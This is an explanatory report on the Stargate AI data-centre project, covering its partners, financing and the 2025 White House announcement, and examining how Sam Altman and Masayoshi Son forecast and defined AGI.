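# AGI forecasts in the case for the Stargate AI data centre project

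## How Stargate came about and the terms needed to follow it

Stargate is a project to build data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025 with SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, and Oracle, an American software and cloud-computing company. MGX, an investment fund from Abu Dhabi, was the fourth backer. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the partners intended to invest $500 billion over four years in computing infrastructure for OpenAI and to begin spending the first $100 billion immediately.

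In the announcement they signed, OpenAI and SoftBank called the project a critical step on the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at intellectual work. A few days earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told Donald Trump by telephone that the industry would reach AGI during Trump's second term, according to Kang and Metz's February 2025 New York Times report, *How Altman sidestepped Musk to win over President Trump*. The case for Stargate therefore combines a prediction about technology with a plan for construction and borrowing, and either could succeed without the other.

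### The partners and what each wanted

OpenAI wanted computing power, which it had long rented from Microsoft, its largest investor. The Information reported that by late 2024 Altman was not getting enough capacity from Microsoft to stay ahead of rivals. OpenAI took operational responsibility for the new company, Stargate, and SoftBank took financial responsibility. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, became chairman.

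SoftBank had already invested in OpenAI and was now investing more. It also took on raising debt for the first $100 billion, part of which the partners planned to borrow from outside lenders, as Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025) reported two days after the announcement. Fortune (2025) quoted Son at the White House as saying that AGI was "not the goal" and that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field, would come after it. An investor who believes that has a reason to borrow heavily now for an early share.

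Oracle's interest was more ordinary. It sells cloud computing, which means renting out computers over the internet. *Elon Musk fumes as Trump’s Stargate AI announcement elevates arch-rival Sam Altman* (Meyer, 2025) put its share of the cloud market at 3%, against 20% for Microsoft's Azure. A single customer that needed as much computing as OpenAI could increase that share. When Oracle (2024) announced its first agreement to supply OpenAI, its co-founder Larry Ellison spoke of "unlimited demand" for Oracle's AI infrastructure.

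Abu Dhabi set up MGX, the least familiar of the four, in March 2024, with the state investor Mubadala and the AI company G42 as founding partners and a goal of more than $100 billion in assets. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, oversees it, and Magzter's *The Abu Dhabi fund helping bankroll Trump's $100 billion AI plan* describes it as a tool in the country's push for dominance in AI. Semafor reports that MGX also aims to diversify Abu Dhabi's economy, and that it has also invested in xAI and Anthropic, two of OpenAI's competitors. Its investment in Stargate therefore suggests a bet on AI in general more than a view about OpenAI.

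The announcement listed Oracle, OpenAI, Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia and the chip designer Arm as technology partners. The last three were not among the initial equity funders.

The name "Stargate" now covers more than the company these four founded. In a joint statement with OpenAI and Oracle in September 2025, SoftBank (2025) used it for OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which included five new sites, the existing one in Texas and projects with the cloud company CoreWeave. This report calls the January 2025 company, Stargate LLC, "the joint venture" and the wider collection of deals "the Stargate programme". Money spent on the programme was not necessarily spent by the joint venture.

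### AGI, compute and gigawatts

AGI has no agreed definition. It commonly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and Kang and Metz similarly describe it as the hypothetical moment when technology matches human intelligence. These definitions leave open which people, which work, and who decides. OpenAI and Microsoft have had to address who decides, because some of Microsoft's rights under their contract last only until OpenAI reaches AGI. Under the terms Microsoft (2025) published in October 2025, an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and the two companies' revenue-sharing agreement runs until the panel has done so. Microsoft's summary gives no test for the panel to apply. A forecast that AGI will arrive by a certain year can be checked only once the forecaster has defined AGI.

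Compute is the computing power that AI models use. Developers need it to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers over enormous quantities of data, and to run the model each time somebody uses it. Both jobs run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), specialised chips that do many calculations at once. In March 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's coming Blackwell GPU would cost $30,000 to $40,000.

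The industry measures large data centres by the electricity they draw, since power tends to limit how many chips a site can hold. The unit is the gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW). According to Ghaffary's *OpenAI pitched White House on need of massive 5GW data center buildout*, five gigawatts is about the output of five nuclear reactors, or enough for almost 3 million homes. The first two buildings at Stargate's Texas site have a capacity of 206 MW for up to 100,000 GPUs, or about two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and everything else on the site.

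### How a data centre gets paid for

The firm that announces a data centre often does not pay for it. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, describes a common arrangement. Investors create a separate company to own the site and put in equity, which is owners' money and bears the first losses. The company then borrows the rest, usually the larger part, from banks, insurers or private credit funds (investment funds that lend directly to businesses). A technology company signs a long lease on the site, and its rent covers the interest and loan repayments.

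The financing depends on the tenant. Lenders will lend against a half-finished building if a strong company has promised to pay rent on it for years. If the tenant looks weaker, they may ask for a backstop, which is a promise by somebody else to pay if the tenant cannot. The tenant gets a data centre without buying one and keeps most of the debt off its own books. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing", because a lease that a company cannot escape is economically close to a loan.

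The Texas site, at Abilene, follows this pattern. Crusoe, a data centre developer, builds and operates it, and owns it jointly with funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl and a smaller investor, Primary Digital Infrastructure. Oracle installs its computers there and rents the computing power to OpenAI. The research firm Sacra lists a 15-year lease, $9.6 billion of debt from the bank JPMorgan and $5 billion of equity from Crusoe and Blue Owl, so lenders supplied about two-thirds of the money.

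The building also costs less than the equipment inside it. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) uses a rule of thumb that a quarter of the spending on a new data centre goes on the structure and three quarters on the equipment. Most of the money may therefore still be unspent when the building is finished.

### The Microsoft plan and the shortage of computers

The name Stargate is older than the joint venture. After ChatGPT's success in 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI began to plan a series of ever larger supercomputers. Microsoft's staff called the biggest one Mercury. OpenAI called it Stargate, after the 1994 film about a device for instant travel between solar systems, according to reporting by The Information quoted in the technology writer M.G. Siegler's *From 'Space Balls' to 'Stargate'*.

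The public first heard of Stargate in March 2024, when The Information reported plans for a machine with millions of chips that could cost $100 billion, about 100 times as much as some of the biggest data centres then in operation. Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024) described a plan with five phases, the third of which was about half done. The fourth, a smaller machine, would follow around 2026, and Stargate, the fifth, would start up in 2028. Later reporting quoted by Siegler has the two companies discussing a date around 2030. Microsoft would probably pay. The whole plan could cost more than $115 billion, over three times Microsoft's capital spending of the year before.

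By then, Microsoft may already have become reluctant to pay. In the autumn of 2023, Altman had asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for billions more. Nadella was willing at first, but after OpenAI's board abruptly dismissed Altman in November, and he returned five days later, Microsoft reconsidered, according to Metz, Isaac and Griffith (2024), *Microsoft-OpenAI ties shows signs of fraying due to concerns over stability*. Kang and Metz link the episode to Stargate in a passage that Siegler reproduces in *The $500B Phone Call*. Citing two people familiar with the negotiations, they write that Nadella was "spooked" and decided against funding it. That is hard to reconcile with the March 2024 report, in which executives at both companies were still drawing up plans and Microsoft was the likely payer, unless Nadella decided later.

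OpenAI meanwhile wanted computers sooner than Microsoft could deliver them. Gardizy, Holmes and Efrati reported in *OpenAI Leaders Say Microsoft Isn’t Moving Fast Enough to Supply Servers* that Altman and the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told some employees in October 2024, just after a $6.6 billion funding round, that the company would do more to arrange its own data centres and chips. Friar had already told shareholders that Microsoft was too slow. Data Center Dynamics noted that the complaint grew stronger when Elon Musk's xAI quickly built a giant cluster of chips in Memphis.

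Musk had talked with Oracle and Crusoe about a site for xAI at Abilene, then chose to build on his own, and Altman took xAI's place. In June 2024 OpenAI agreed to rent hundreds of megawatts there from Oracle. The property news service Bisnow reported that Microsoft was technically a party to the agreement, but that OpenAI and Oracle negotiated it between themselves. The Decoder put the deal at $10 billion and noted that Microsoft had agreed to allow it. Oracle's announcement presented the arrangement as an extension of Microsoft's Azure, although OpenAI was turning to another provider.

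Construction began that same month, according to Husch Blackwell, Crusoe's law firm. On 15 October 2024, three weeks before the presidential election, Crusoe (2024) announced a $3.4 billion venture with Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure to fund the first two buildings at the first Stargate site. It said one large company had leased all of the space long term.

### Two administrations

OpenAI sought help from Washington throughout 2024. After Altman attended a meeting at the Biden White House in September, the company gave officials a document on the benefits of building 5 GW data centres in various states. Data Center Dynamics later published its main figures. One such site would cover 30 million square feet and hold two million GPUs. It would cost $100 billion and bring in $40 billion a year, in 2028 dollars. At the price Huang had quoted for a Blackwell chip, two million of them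 would cost $60 to $80 billion, which is roughly consistent with the rule that equipment makes up three quarters of the total cost. A source at OpenAI called the 5 GW figure "illustrative". The cost estimate was low by later standards. It works out at $20 billion a gigawatt, whereas the $500 billion and 10 GW in SoftBank's September 2025 statement work out at $50 billion a gigawatt.

Meyer (2024) tied the request to OpenAI's ambition to build AI as intelligent as people. Ghaffary and Data Center Dynamics report three arguments from the document, on jobs, economic growth and competition with China, and neither account mentions a date for AGI. Joe Dominguez, who runs Constellation Energy, had heard that Altman was talking of five to seven such sites and told Bloomberg, "I don't believe it's feasible as an engineer." His company had just agreed to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island for Microsoft.

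The Biden administration set up a task force on AI data centres and, in its last days, ordered federal agencies to find public land for them. But officials worried about the foreign investment that a $100 billion project would need, so the partners waited, according to Siegler's summary of Kang and Metz. According to a Wall Street Journal account republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, Biden's limits on AI chip exports had also frustrated Altman's efforts to build in the Middle East and attract investors from the region.

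OpenAI was also courting the Republicans. In June 2024 two of its executives, Greg Brockman and Brad Lightcap, met Trump in a Las Vegas hotel room and showed him an unreleased video generator. They pitched the technology to Trump, a property developer, as a building project, explaining how much electricity and construction it required. After the election, Musk's closeness to Trump kept Altman at a distance, so Altman worked through intermediaries, including Ellison, who had known Trump for years. The phone call about AGI came on the Friday before the inauguration.

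Kang and Metz state that Stargate "had been in the works for months", and that Altman and the partners timed the announcement so that Trump could take credit for it in his first days in office. Dated announcements from Oracle and Crusoe support the first claim for the Abilene site. The claim about timing rests on the newspaper's interviews. Meyer, writing the morning after the announcement, found it unclear what Trump's team had contributed to the deal. Altman may still have had a reason to thank the president publicly. If the partners had been waiting for Gulf money, the change of administration may have made a larger venture possible, even though it had nothing to do with the start of work in Texas.

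### Microsoft gives up its exclusive position

The remaining obstacle was OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. OpenAI had taken more than $13 billion from Microsoft and agreed in return to buy computing power only from Microsoft, so the Oracle deal of June 2024 had needed Microsoft's consent. On the day of the White House announcement, Microsoft (2025) disclosed that it had given up this exclusivity on new capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal. Microsoft would still get the first choice on whether to host OpenAI's work, but OpenAI could go to a competitor if Microsoft could not meet its needs (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, mainly for research and for training models.

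Until 2030, Microsoft would keep its share of OpenAI's revenue and the right to use OpenAI's technology in its own products. Outside developers would still have to go through Azure to build on OpenAI's models. But Microsoft no longer had a de facto duty to finance whatever OpenAI thought it needed next. Meyer inferred from Oracle's role that Microsoft had been offered the Stargate work and had declined. Microsoft was still investing heavily in AI, with $80 billion of its own spending planned for that fiscal year.

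Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal after nine months, in an October 2025 agreement under which OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services.

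## What was said at the White House on 21 January 2025

Trump introduced Stargate on his first full day back in office, shortly after 5 p.m. in the Roosevelt Room, with Ellison, Son and Altman beside him. The official transcript, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (Trump, 2025), shows that little of the event concerned AI. Roll Call's *Donald Trump Announces AI Infrastructure Initiative* (2025) times the event at 46 minutes, of which Ellison spoke for just over three, Son for about two and Altman for 72 seconds. Reporters asked mostly about pardons, tariffs and the war in Ukraine. One asked about data centres, but nobody asked what AGI meant or where $500 billion would come from.

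### The reasons each speaker gave

Trump began by saying that Stargate would put "$500 billion at least" into AI infrastructure and create more than 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately". He said he wanted to keep the technology in the country, adding that "China is a competitor, and others are competitors". He also spoke of an emergency, meaning the electricity supply. He had declared a national energy emergency the day before, and he now promised to make it easy for the companies to build power plants beside their data centres.

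Trump did not mention AGI. He described Stargate as a construction project, much as OpenAI's executives had pitched AI to him in Las Vegas the previous June, and praised the "big, beautiful buildings" it would include.

His jobs figure seems inconsistent with the number of people a data centre employs. In November 2024 the Development Corporation of Abilene, the city's development agency, expected 100 skilled jobs from the first phase there (*Lancium’s Clean Campus through Crusoe’s 998,000 Square Foot Data Center Project*, 2024). Its *Project Radiance* (2025) listed 400 direct jobs and a $47 billion investment for all eight buildings later planned at the site, or nearly $120 million per job. Construction employs far more people, but most of that work ends when the buildings are finished. Crusoe (2025) had about 2,000 workers a day on the site in March 2025 and expected nearly 5,000. A national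 programme, counting suppliers, might pass 100,000 jobs over several years, but nothing at Abilene suggested that it would do so almost immediately.

Ellison spoke next, mainly about medicine. His first example was electronic health records. With AI, he said, a doctor on a remote reservation could see how a specialist at Stanford or at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, would treat the same patient. Later, after Trump asked about cancer, Ellison returned to the lectern and described a personal vaccine. He said tumours shed small fragments into the blood, so AI could find a cancer early from a blood test. Laboratories would then sequence the tumour's genes, and AI would help design a vaccine for that patient from the sequence. Robots could make the vaccine in about 48 hours.

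Ellison's 48-hour figure covered only the manufacture of the vaccine. He did not mention clinical trials or say what year patients might receive it. He did not mention AGI either, and his examples do not obviously need it, since a program that reads blood tests well would be useful even if it could do nothing else.

Son was the first to bring up AGI, but he began with the money. He said he had promised Trump $100 billion in December, Trump had told him to "go for $200", and he had now come back with $500 billion. VOA (2024) reported the December promise as $100 billion in American companies over four years, with 100,000 jobs. Son's account makes Stargate sound like an enlarged version of that pledge, but a few minutes later Trump counted the two separately, saying Stargate came "in addition" to $100 to $200 billion from Son. Neither man explained how much of the money was new.

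Son then said that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that superintelligence would follow and solve problems mankind had never expected to solve. He gave no evidence and did not define either term. He was the only one of the three executives to present the data centres as a step towards something beyond AGI.

Altman, whose company would use the computers, spoke last. He said he did not have much to add, and he said very little about why the company needed them. He called Stargate "the most important project of this era" because AGI would "get built here", the work would create hundreds of thousands of jobs and a new industry would be centred in the United States. When Trump asked him about medical research, Altman first suggested that Ellison and Son could say more about it, then predicted that people would "see diseases get cured at an unprecedented rate".

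### A deadline for the money and none for AGI

Son told Trump that the partners would start deploying $100 billion at once, "with a goal of making $500 billion within next 4 years, within your term". But he gave no date for AGI when he mentioned it shortly afterwards. Altman gave no date either, though he had given Trump a forecast by telephone a few days earlier.

Son promised only to try to spend the money by January 2029, though a listener could easily have combined the two statements and thought he had promised AGI by then. Anyone can compare $500 billion with what the partners had spent by the end of the term, but "very, very soon" sets no deadline for AGI, and without a definition it is also unclear what would count as achieving it. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, explained AGI to its readers that day simply as "more powerful technology".

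In an interview with Fox News the same evening, Altman again spoke of creating AGI in the United States without saying when. This time he said that the investment was huge and that what it indicated about likely progress, "at least what all of us believe", was "correspondingly huge", according to Mammoth Times' *AI executives praise Trump's Stargate project*, a repost of the Fox story. This fairly describes the partners' confidence, but it does not help to establish that AGI is near, because their belief in AGI was already part of their reason for investing.

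### Who mentioned China

Only Trump named China. He called it a competitor and said the money for Stargate and several other pledges would normally have gone abroad, "in particular, China". He offered no support for this, and the claim is odd for a project whose first site was already under construction in Texas.

Neither the three executives' remarks nor the written announcement by OpenAI and SoftBank mentioned China, though both appealed to the nation in more general terms. Altman said three times in about a minute how glad he was to be doing this in the United States. The announcement promised to "secure American leadership in AI" and to provide "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies". Readers in Washington would have understood "leadership" to mean a lead over China. The announcement did not specify how far ahead the United States was, or what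 would happen if another country reached AGI first.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence (2025)*, a paper on how expectations about AGI shape policy, says Stargate's supporters justify the project by the need to stay competitive in the AI race. That description fits Trump's remarks on 21 January better than the executives'. OpenAI had used competition with China as an argument in its 2024 document for the Biden White House, but at the Stargate announcement Altman and his partners left that argument to Trump.

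### The claim that the project depended on Trump

All three executives told Trump that the project would not have happened without him. Ellison said that without the president it "would simply be impossible". Son said, "We wouldn't have decided unless you won." Altman said that "we wouldn't be able to do this without you", but he was more cautious on Fox that evening, saying that with a different president it "might not have been possible".

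Ellison undercut his own version moments later when he said that the first data centres were already under construction in Texas, with ten buildings of half a million square feet each under way and ten more to follow. That same day, Boak and Miller (2025) pointed out in *Trump holds first news conference, announcing major AI investment* that the executives were crediting Trump for a project that went back to 2024.

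State records confirm that work at Abilene began in June 2024. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) lists the first building as a 482,000-square-foot hall with an estimated cost of $292 million. Construction Equipment Guide's *Stargate Artificial Intelligence Data Center Under Way in Texas* (2025), relying on Business Insider's reading of the filings, reports that work on a second building of almost the same size and cost began in September 2024, so both were under way before the election.

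Ellison was right about the size of each building, but the same records cast doubt on his count of ten under construction. The filing for the third building, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025), dates from February 2025 and gives a start date of 21 March. On 18 March, Crusoe announced that work had begun on six more buildings, which would bring the site to eight. In January, then, the developer and the state had only two buildings on record as under construction. Ellison may have been including planned buildings, but in its March announcement Crusoe planned only eight for OpenAI at Abilene. When the company added two more next door a year later, it was building them for Microsoft, as Fortune (2026) reported.

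Son's claim is harder to dismiss because it concerns SoftBank's decision to invest, and SoftBank could have stayed out of a project that others had already begun. Son said that the partners had agreed and signed on 20 January, the day of the inauguration, and he had also credited Trump's victory for his December pledge. The Biden administration's worries about foreign money in such a project give his claim some support. But the claim is about what Son would have done under a different president, so it cannot be checked, and he made it to the president who had won.

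OpenAI also had a practical reason to want Trump's help. According to Boak and Miller, it had told the Commerce Department in the autumn of 2024 that planning and permits for such projects "can be lengthy and complex, particularly for energy infrastructure". Trump's promise to use emergency powers to speed up power plants was therefore useful. The only question about data centres was whether he would rescind Biden's order on federal land for them. Trump said he would keep it: "That sounds to me like it's something that I would like."

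The evidence suggests that the first two buildings in Texas did not depend on the election, though the much larger venture may have. The executives did not distinguish the buildings from the venture, and Trump had good reason not to ask them to.

### The promise on paper

Trump described the investment in firmer terms than the people responsible for the money did. He said that the new company "will invest" at least $500 billion, while Son called the same sum a goal. In their written announcement, OpenAI and SoftBank said only that the company "intends to invest" it.

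The announcement's promise about the first $100 billion sounds firmer, "We will begin deploying $100 billion immediately," but a company could meet it by spending a first million dollars on a site that week, whether or not it had the rest. The announcement does not say how much each partner would contribute, how much they would borrow or when the $100 billion would run out. Within hours, Elon Musk publicly disputed that the partners had the money.

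The contracts were also incomplete. Son told Trump that the partners had signed the day before, but OpenAI's announcement says that they were still looking at sites across the country "as we finalize definitive agreements". Both can be true if they had signed a preliminary agreement, which is common in large ventures, but Son's audience would not have guessed this. SoftBank's copy of the announcement also carries the company's standard legal notice that forward-looking statements are subject to risks and that actual results may differ.

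The written text states that the new infrastructure is "for OpenAI", but none of the four speakers told the audience that the computers would serve one company. Trump presented Stargate as American infrastructure for the next generation of AI, and Ellison spoke about doctors and patients.

In a joint statement in September 2025, SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle referred to "the full $500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment we announced in January". The January announcement gave no figure in gigawatts and stated an intention rather than a commitment. Stargate's progress against its original promise is therefore best measured using the January wording, which specifies a sum of money over four years.

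### The argument in four premises

Nobody at the White House set out a complete argument for Stargate. The pieces are spread over the speeches and the announcement, and they fit together as follows:

1. AGI is near.
2. Building it takes a vast amount of compute.
3. It must be built in America first.
4. These partners can pay for the compute in time.

If all four hold, it makes sense for the partners to spend $500 billion quickly and for the government to clear the way.

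The first premise is Son's claim that AGI was coming "very, very soon". The second, that reaching AGI requires massive computing power, was barely stated. The January announcement calls Stargate "critical on the path" to AGI without explaining why. The fullest early explanation came ten weeks later in SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), which says that better OpenAI models were the key to AGI and superintelligence, that "massive computing power is essential", and that SoftBank had announced Stargate "to that end". This too is an assertion, and SoftBank did not estimate how much compute AGI would take or explain why that compute would cost close to $500 billion.

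The third premise combines Altman's phrase "built here" with Trump's reference to a competitor. The word "first" is an inference from Trump's remarks and the phrase "American leadership", but the argument depends on it, because if it made no difference who built AGI first, the country could wait for cheaper chips and more power stations. The fourth premise rests on Son's timetable and SoftBank's financial responsibility for the venture.

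If the first premise failed, Stargate might still be a sound business, since people would pay to use AI that falls well short of AGI. Ellison's medical examples and Trump's construction jobs would still count in its favour, but the urgency would be gone. If the second failed, AGI might arrive on schedule with little help from Stargate. If the third failed, the partners could build wherever power was cheapest, and they would have a weaker claim to the president's help. If the fourth failed, the rest of the argument would still be a case for somebody else to build the data centres.

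The first and fourth premises are also in tension. Crusoe expected to finish the eight buildings at Abilene in mid-2026, and Son's timetable ran to January 2029. If AGI was coming "very, very soon", much of the $500 billion would pay for computers that would arrive too late to help create it, although OpenAI could still use them to run it.

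## The executives' claim that AGI would arrive within the presidential term

Altman and Son gave no date for AGI at the White House, but both had already given one elsewhere, and Altman did so again in May. Altman's deadline was always the end of Trump's term on 20 January 2029, though he became more certain of it and described AGI differently from one occasion to the next. Son forecast a number of years from the day he spoke, and by AGI he meant something far more capable than Altman did.

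### "Probably" in January 2025

Altman first made the forecast in an interview that Bloomberg Businessweek published on 5 January 2025, two weeks before the inauguration. "I think AGI will probably get developed during this president's term," he said, as quoted in *Be Wary Of Sam Altman's AI Doublespeak* (2025), NDTV's reprint of a Bloomberg Opinion column by Parmy Olson. The word "probably" means only that he put the odds above even. He also didn't say who would develop AGI, so his forecast would come true if one of OpenAI's rivals got there first, with or without Stargate.

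Time reported that Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term" in the same interview. He also said his earlier prediction that OpenAI would build AGI in 2025, ten years after its founding, had been "totally random". Olson thought the new prediction was just as speculative, but Altman gave some reasons for it, mainly in an essay he posted at about the same time.

Altman gave Trump the forecast directly in a 25-minute telephone call on 17 January, twelve days after the interview appeared. Kang and Metz, citing three people familiar with the call, report that Altman told Trump the technology industry would achieve AGI during his administration. According to the same people, he also said that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had completed a $100 billion deal to build data centres, with the aim of reaching AGI before competitors from China.

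Kang and Metz paraphrase the forecast. They write that AGI "would" arrive, without the "probably" of the Bloomberg interview, but the people who described the call or the newspaper could have dropped that qualification. Either Altman or the people who described the call also made the deal sound more settled than it was by calling it "completed", since the partners were still finalising their agreements four days later.

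### Cautions in the same weeks

In public, OpenAI's staff tried to lower expectations that week. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, had suggested that the company was close to a breakthrough, and a rumour spread on X that it had already built AGI in secret. On the day of Altman's call with Trump, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown complained on X about "vague AI hype" and wrote that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain". On 20 January, the day of the inauguration, Altman wrote, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it," and told followers to cut their expectations "100x". Nolan (2025) reports both posts in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*.

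Altman's post said that OpenAI did not have AGI and would not release it in February. This does not contradict what he told Trump, since he could still expect AGI by 2029. But he gave his followers a warning that does not appear in the published account of the call. A sense of the uncertainty would have been at least as useful to Trump, who was about to lend the support of his office to a $500 billion plan, as it was to followers excited about a product launch.

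In December 2024, the month before the pitch, Altman guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people expected and would "matter much less", because the world would go on in mostly the same way. In May 2025 he told the Senate that AGI would be "the most powerful tool ever created". The December remark is harder to reconcile with the pitch, because if AGI changes little at first, there is less value in building quickly to reach it a few months before China.

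In December, Altman said that a long stretch of further progress would lead from AGI to superintelligence, which moves the important event to a later date. Time notes that he had previously written only that superintelligence was possible within "a few thousand days". Even 2,000 days is about five and a half years, longer than a presidential term.

### "Confident" in May 2025

Altman (2025) gave the firmest version of the forecast in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, his written statement for the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing "Winning the AI Race" on 8 May 2025. He recalled that his co-founder Greg Brockman had told a Senate hearing in 2016 that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away. He wrote that OpenAI was "now confident that we'll reach that milestone during President Trump's time in office".

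In four months, Altman had gone from "probably" to "confident". He had also moved from "I think" to "we", which made the forecast the company's position as well as his own. He made the later forecast in a prepared text for a legislature, where a company has time to choose its words, rather than in answer to an interviewer. He still gave no probability, so nobody can say exactly how much stronger the forecast was.

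The testimony attributes the confidence to scientific progress since 2016 but mentions nothing that had happened since January. One possible reason from that period is o3, a model that OpenAI had been testing in December and scientists were using by May. Altman told one senator that researchers at the national laboratories had found earlier models interesting but called the newest ones a "legitimate game changer" for their work.

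The AGI forecast never came up in Altman's discussion with the Senate committee, which *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reproduces. Altman said his written testimony covered the basics, put his script aside and talked about learning to program in an attic in St Louis. John Fetterman came closest to raising the forecast when he asked about the singularity, a supposed point at which AI starts to improve itself and change becomes very hard to predict. Altman gave no date and recommended "humility and some caution". When Gary Peters asked about job losses, Altman replied, "I don't think anyone knows exactly how fast this is going to go," but added that it could be pretty fast.

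A person can be unsure about the speed of change and still be confident that AGI will arrive within three years and eight months, the time then left in the term. But Altman's views would have seemed less definite to someone who only watched the hearing than to someone who read his statement.

The statement also contains forecasts for the years in between, and their wording becomes less confident with each year. In 2025 OpenAI "will release" tools for sophisticated software engineering and agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as making a doctor's appointment. In 2026 AI "may unlock" a wave of scientific breakthroughs by designing experiments. In 2027 robots "could push" the productivity gains into the physical world. AGI is a larger achievement than any of these, yet the wording for AGI is firm again. Altman did not explain why he was confident about AGI by January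 2029 when his forecast for 2027 was only a "could", although the extra time does make success more likely. Later in the year he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised not to see "extraordinarily capable models" by 2030, according to Fortune (2025), which may be after the term ends.

### Three definitions of AGI from one company

A forecast with the same deadline becomes easier to meet if the forecaster lowers the standard. OpenAI's oldest definition of AGI is in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, Brockman gave that definition to a House committee in June of that year: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is demanding because the systems must work largely without supervision and do better than people, not merely as well, at most of the work that people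 are paid for. The definition does not exclude physical work, so meeting it could require robots.

In the Bloomberg interview, Altman raised questions about what would count as AGI rather than defining it. He wondered whether an AI would have to decide for itself to become a doctor, whether it would have to match the best people in a field or only the 98th percentile, and how autonomous it would need to be. *Altman* (Keegan, 2025) reports that he had no "deep, precise answers" yet. His one concrete example was an AI that a company could hire as a remote employee and that would be a great software engineer, which he thought many people would call "AGI-ish". PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reports that OpenAI also had a five-level scale for measuring progress, and that Altman said some people would call each level AGI.

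The Senate testimony calls AGI "a weakly defined term" and then describes it as a system that can "tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". Altman had used the same words in his February essay *Three Observations*. Every requirement is looser than in the Charter. The system no longer has to be autonomous, it has to match people rather than outperform them, and "many fields" may cover much less than most paid work. "Human level" could mean the level of a beginner or an expert, and "increasingly complex" sets no threshold that a system must reach to count as AGI.

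In the February essay, Altman (2025) asked readers to imagine a software agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. It would need "lots of human supervision" and would be surprisingly bad at some things. He then extended the example to every field of knowledge work. OpenAI could plausibly say that such an agent met the definition in the testimony, but it would not meet the Charter's, because an agent that needs a lot of supervision is not highly autonomous.

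This makes the change from "probably" to "confident" hard to interpret. In his January essay, Altman wrote of AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", which Time read alongside the Charter definition. If he had the Charter in mind in January and the looser wording in May, he could have grown more confident without learning anything new about AI. He may also have meant much the same thing throughout. The Bloomberg interview does not settle which is true, because he declined to say exactly what he was forecasting.

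OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained a further definition of AGI until October 2025, when the two companies handed the decision on whether it had been reached to a panel of experts. Time, citing The Information, reports that under this definition OpenAI would have AGI when it had a system capable of generating the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. OpenAI's board had the final decision, at its "reasonable discretion". OpenAI reportedly did not expect to make any profit until 2029, the year in which the presidential term ends. The board could have declared AGI before then, because the test concerned what a system could earn and not what it had earned, but that would have been a bold claim from a company still losing money. Altman added a footnote to *Three Observations* to say that his use of the word AGI there did not alter the Microsoft definition,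 so OpenAI was using one meaning with the public and another with its largest investor.

### Son's dates and his stricter standard

Son had talked for years about machines overtaking people, usually calling it the singularity, before he put a date on it. In October 2023, at SoftBank World, the company's conference for businesses, he said AGI would come within ten years. Bridge reported in *SoftBank CEO Son says artificial general intelligence will come within 10 years* that Son believed he was the only person who expected it that soon. He then shortened the forecast three times. In June 2024 he said three to five years, according to Verdict, and in October 2024 he told SoftBank's business customers two to three years, according to The Japan Times.

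Son last changed his forecast at an event for Japanese companies in Tokyo on 3 February 2025, less than two weeks after the Stargate announcement. He and Altman were there to present a joint venture to sell OpenAI's technology in Japan (SoftBank, 2025). Son told the guests that their firms accounted for about half of the country's economic output. He said AGI would arrive "much earlier" than the two to three years he had previously forecast, according to Business Today's *SoftBank’s Masayoshi Son says AGI will arrive ‘much earlier,’ expands AI push* (2025).

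| Date of forecast | Time to AGI | Implied date | How intelligent Son said AGI would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Within 10 years | By October 2033 | Ten times all human intelligence combined |
| June 2024 | 3 to 5 years | June 2027 to June 2029 | Ten times as clever as humans |
| October 2024 | 2 to 3 years | October 2026 to October 2027 | No figure reported |
| February 2025 | "Much earlier" than 2 to 3 years | Before October 2026 | No figure reported |

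The final date assumes that Son was still counting from October 2024. If he was counting from the day he spoke, it becomes some time before February 2027. His June 2024 range ended five months after the end of Trump's term. On either reading, his next two forecasts fell within the term, more than a year before its end.

Between October 2023 and October 2024, the date by which Son expected AGI came forward by six years. OpenAI's launch of the first of a new type of model in 2024 could justify a revision, but one this large also suggests that his original estimate of ten years was not careful. Bridge reported for Reuters that Son's earlier predictions about the mobile internet had largely come true, while those about the internet of things, the connection of everyday objects to the network, had not.

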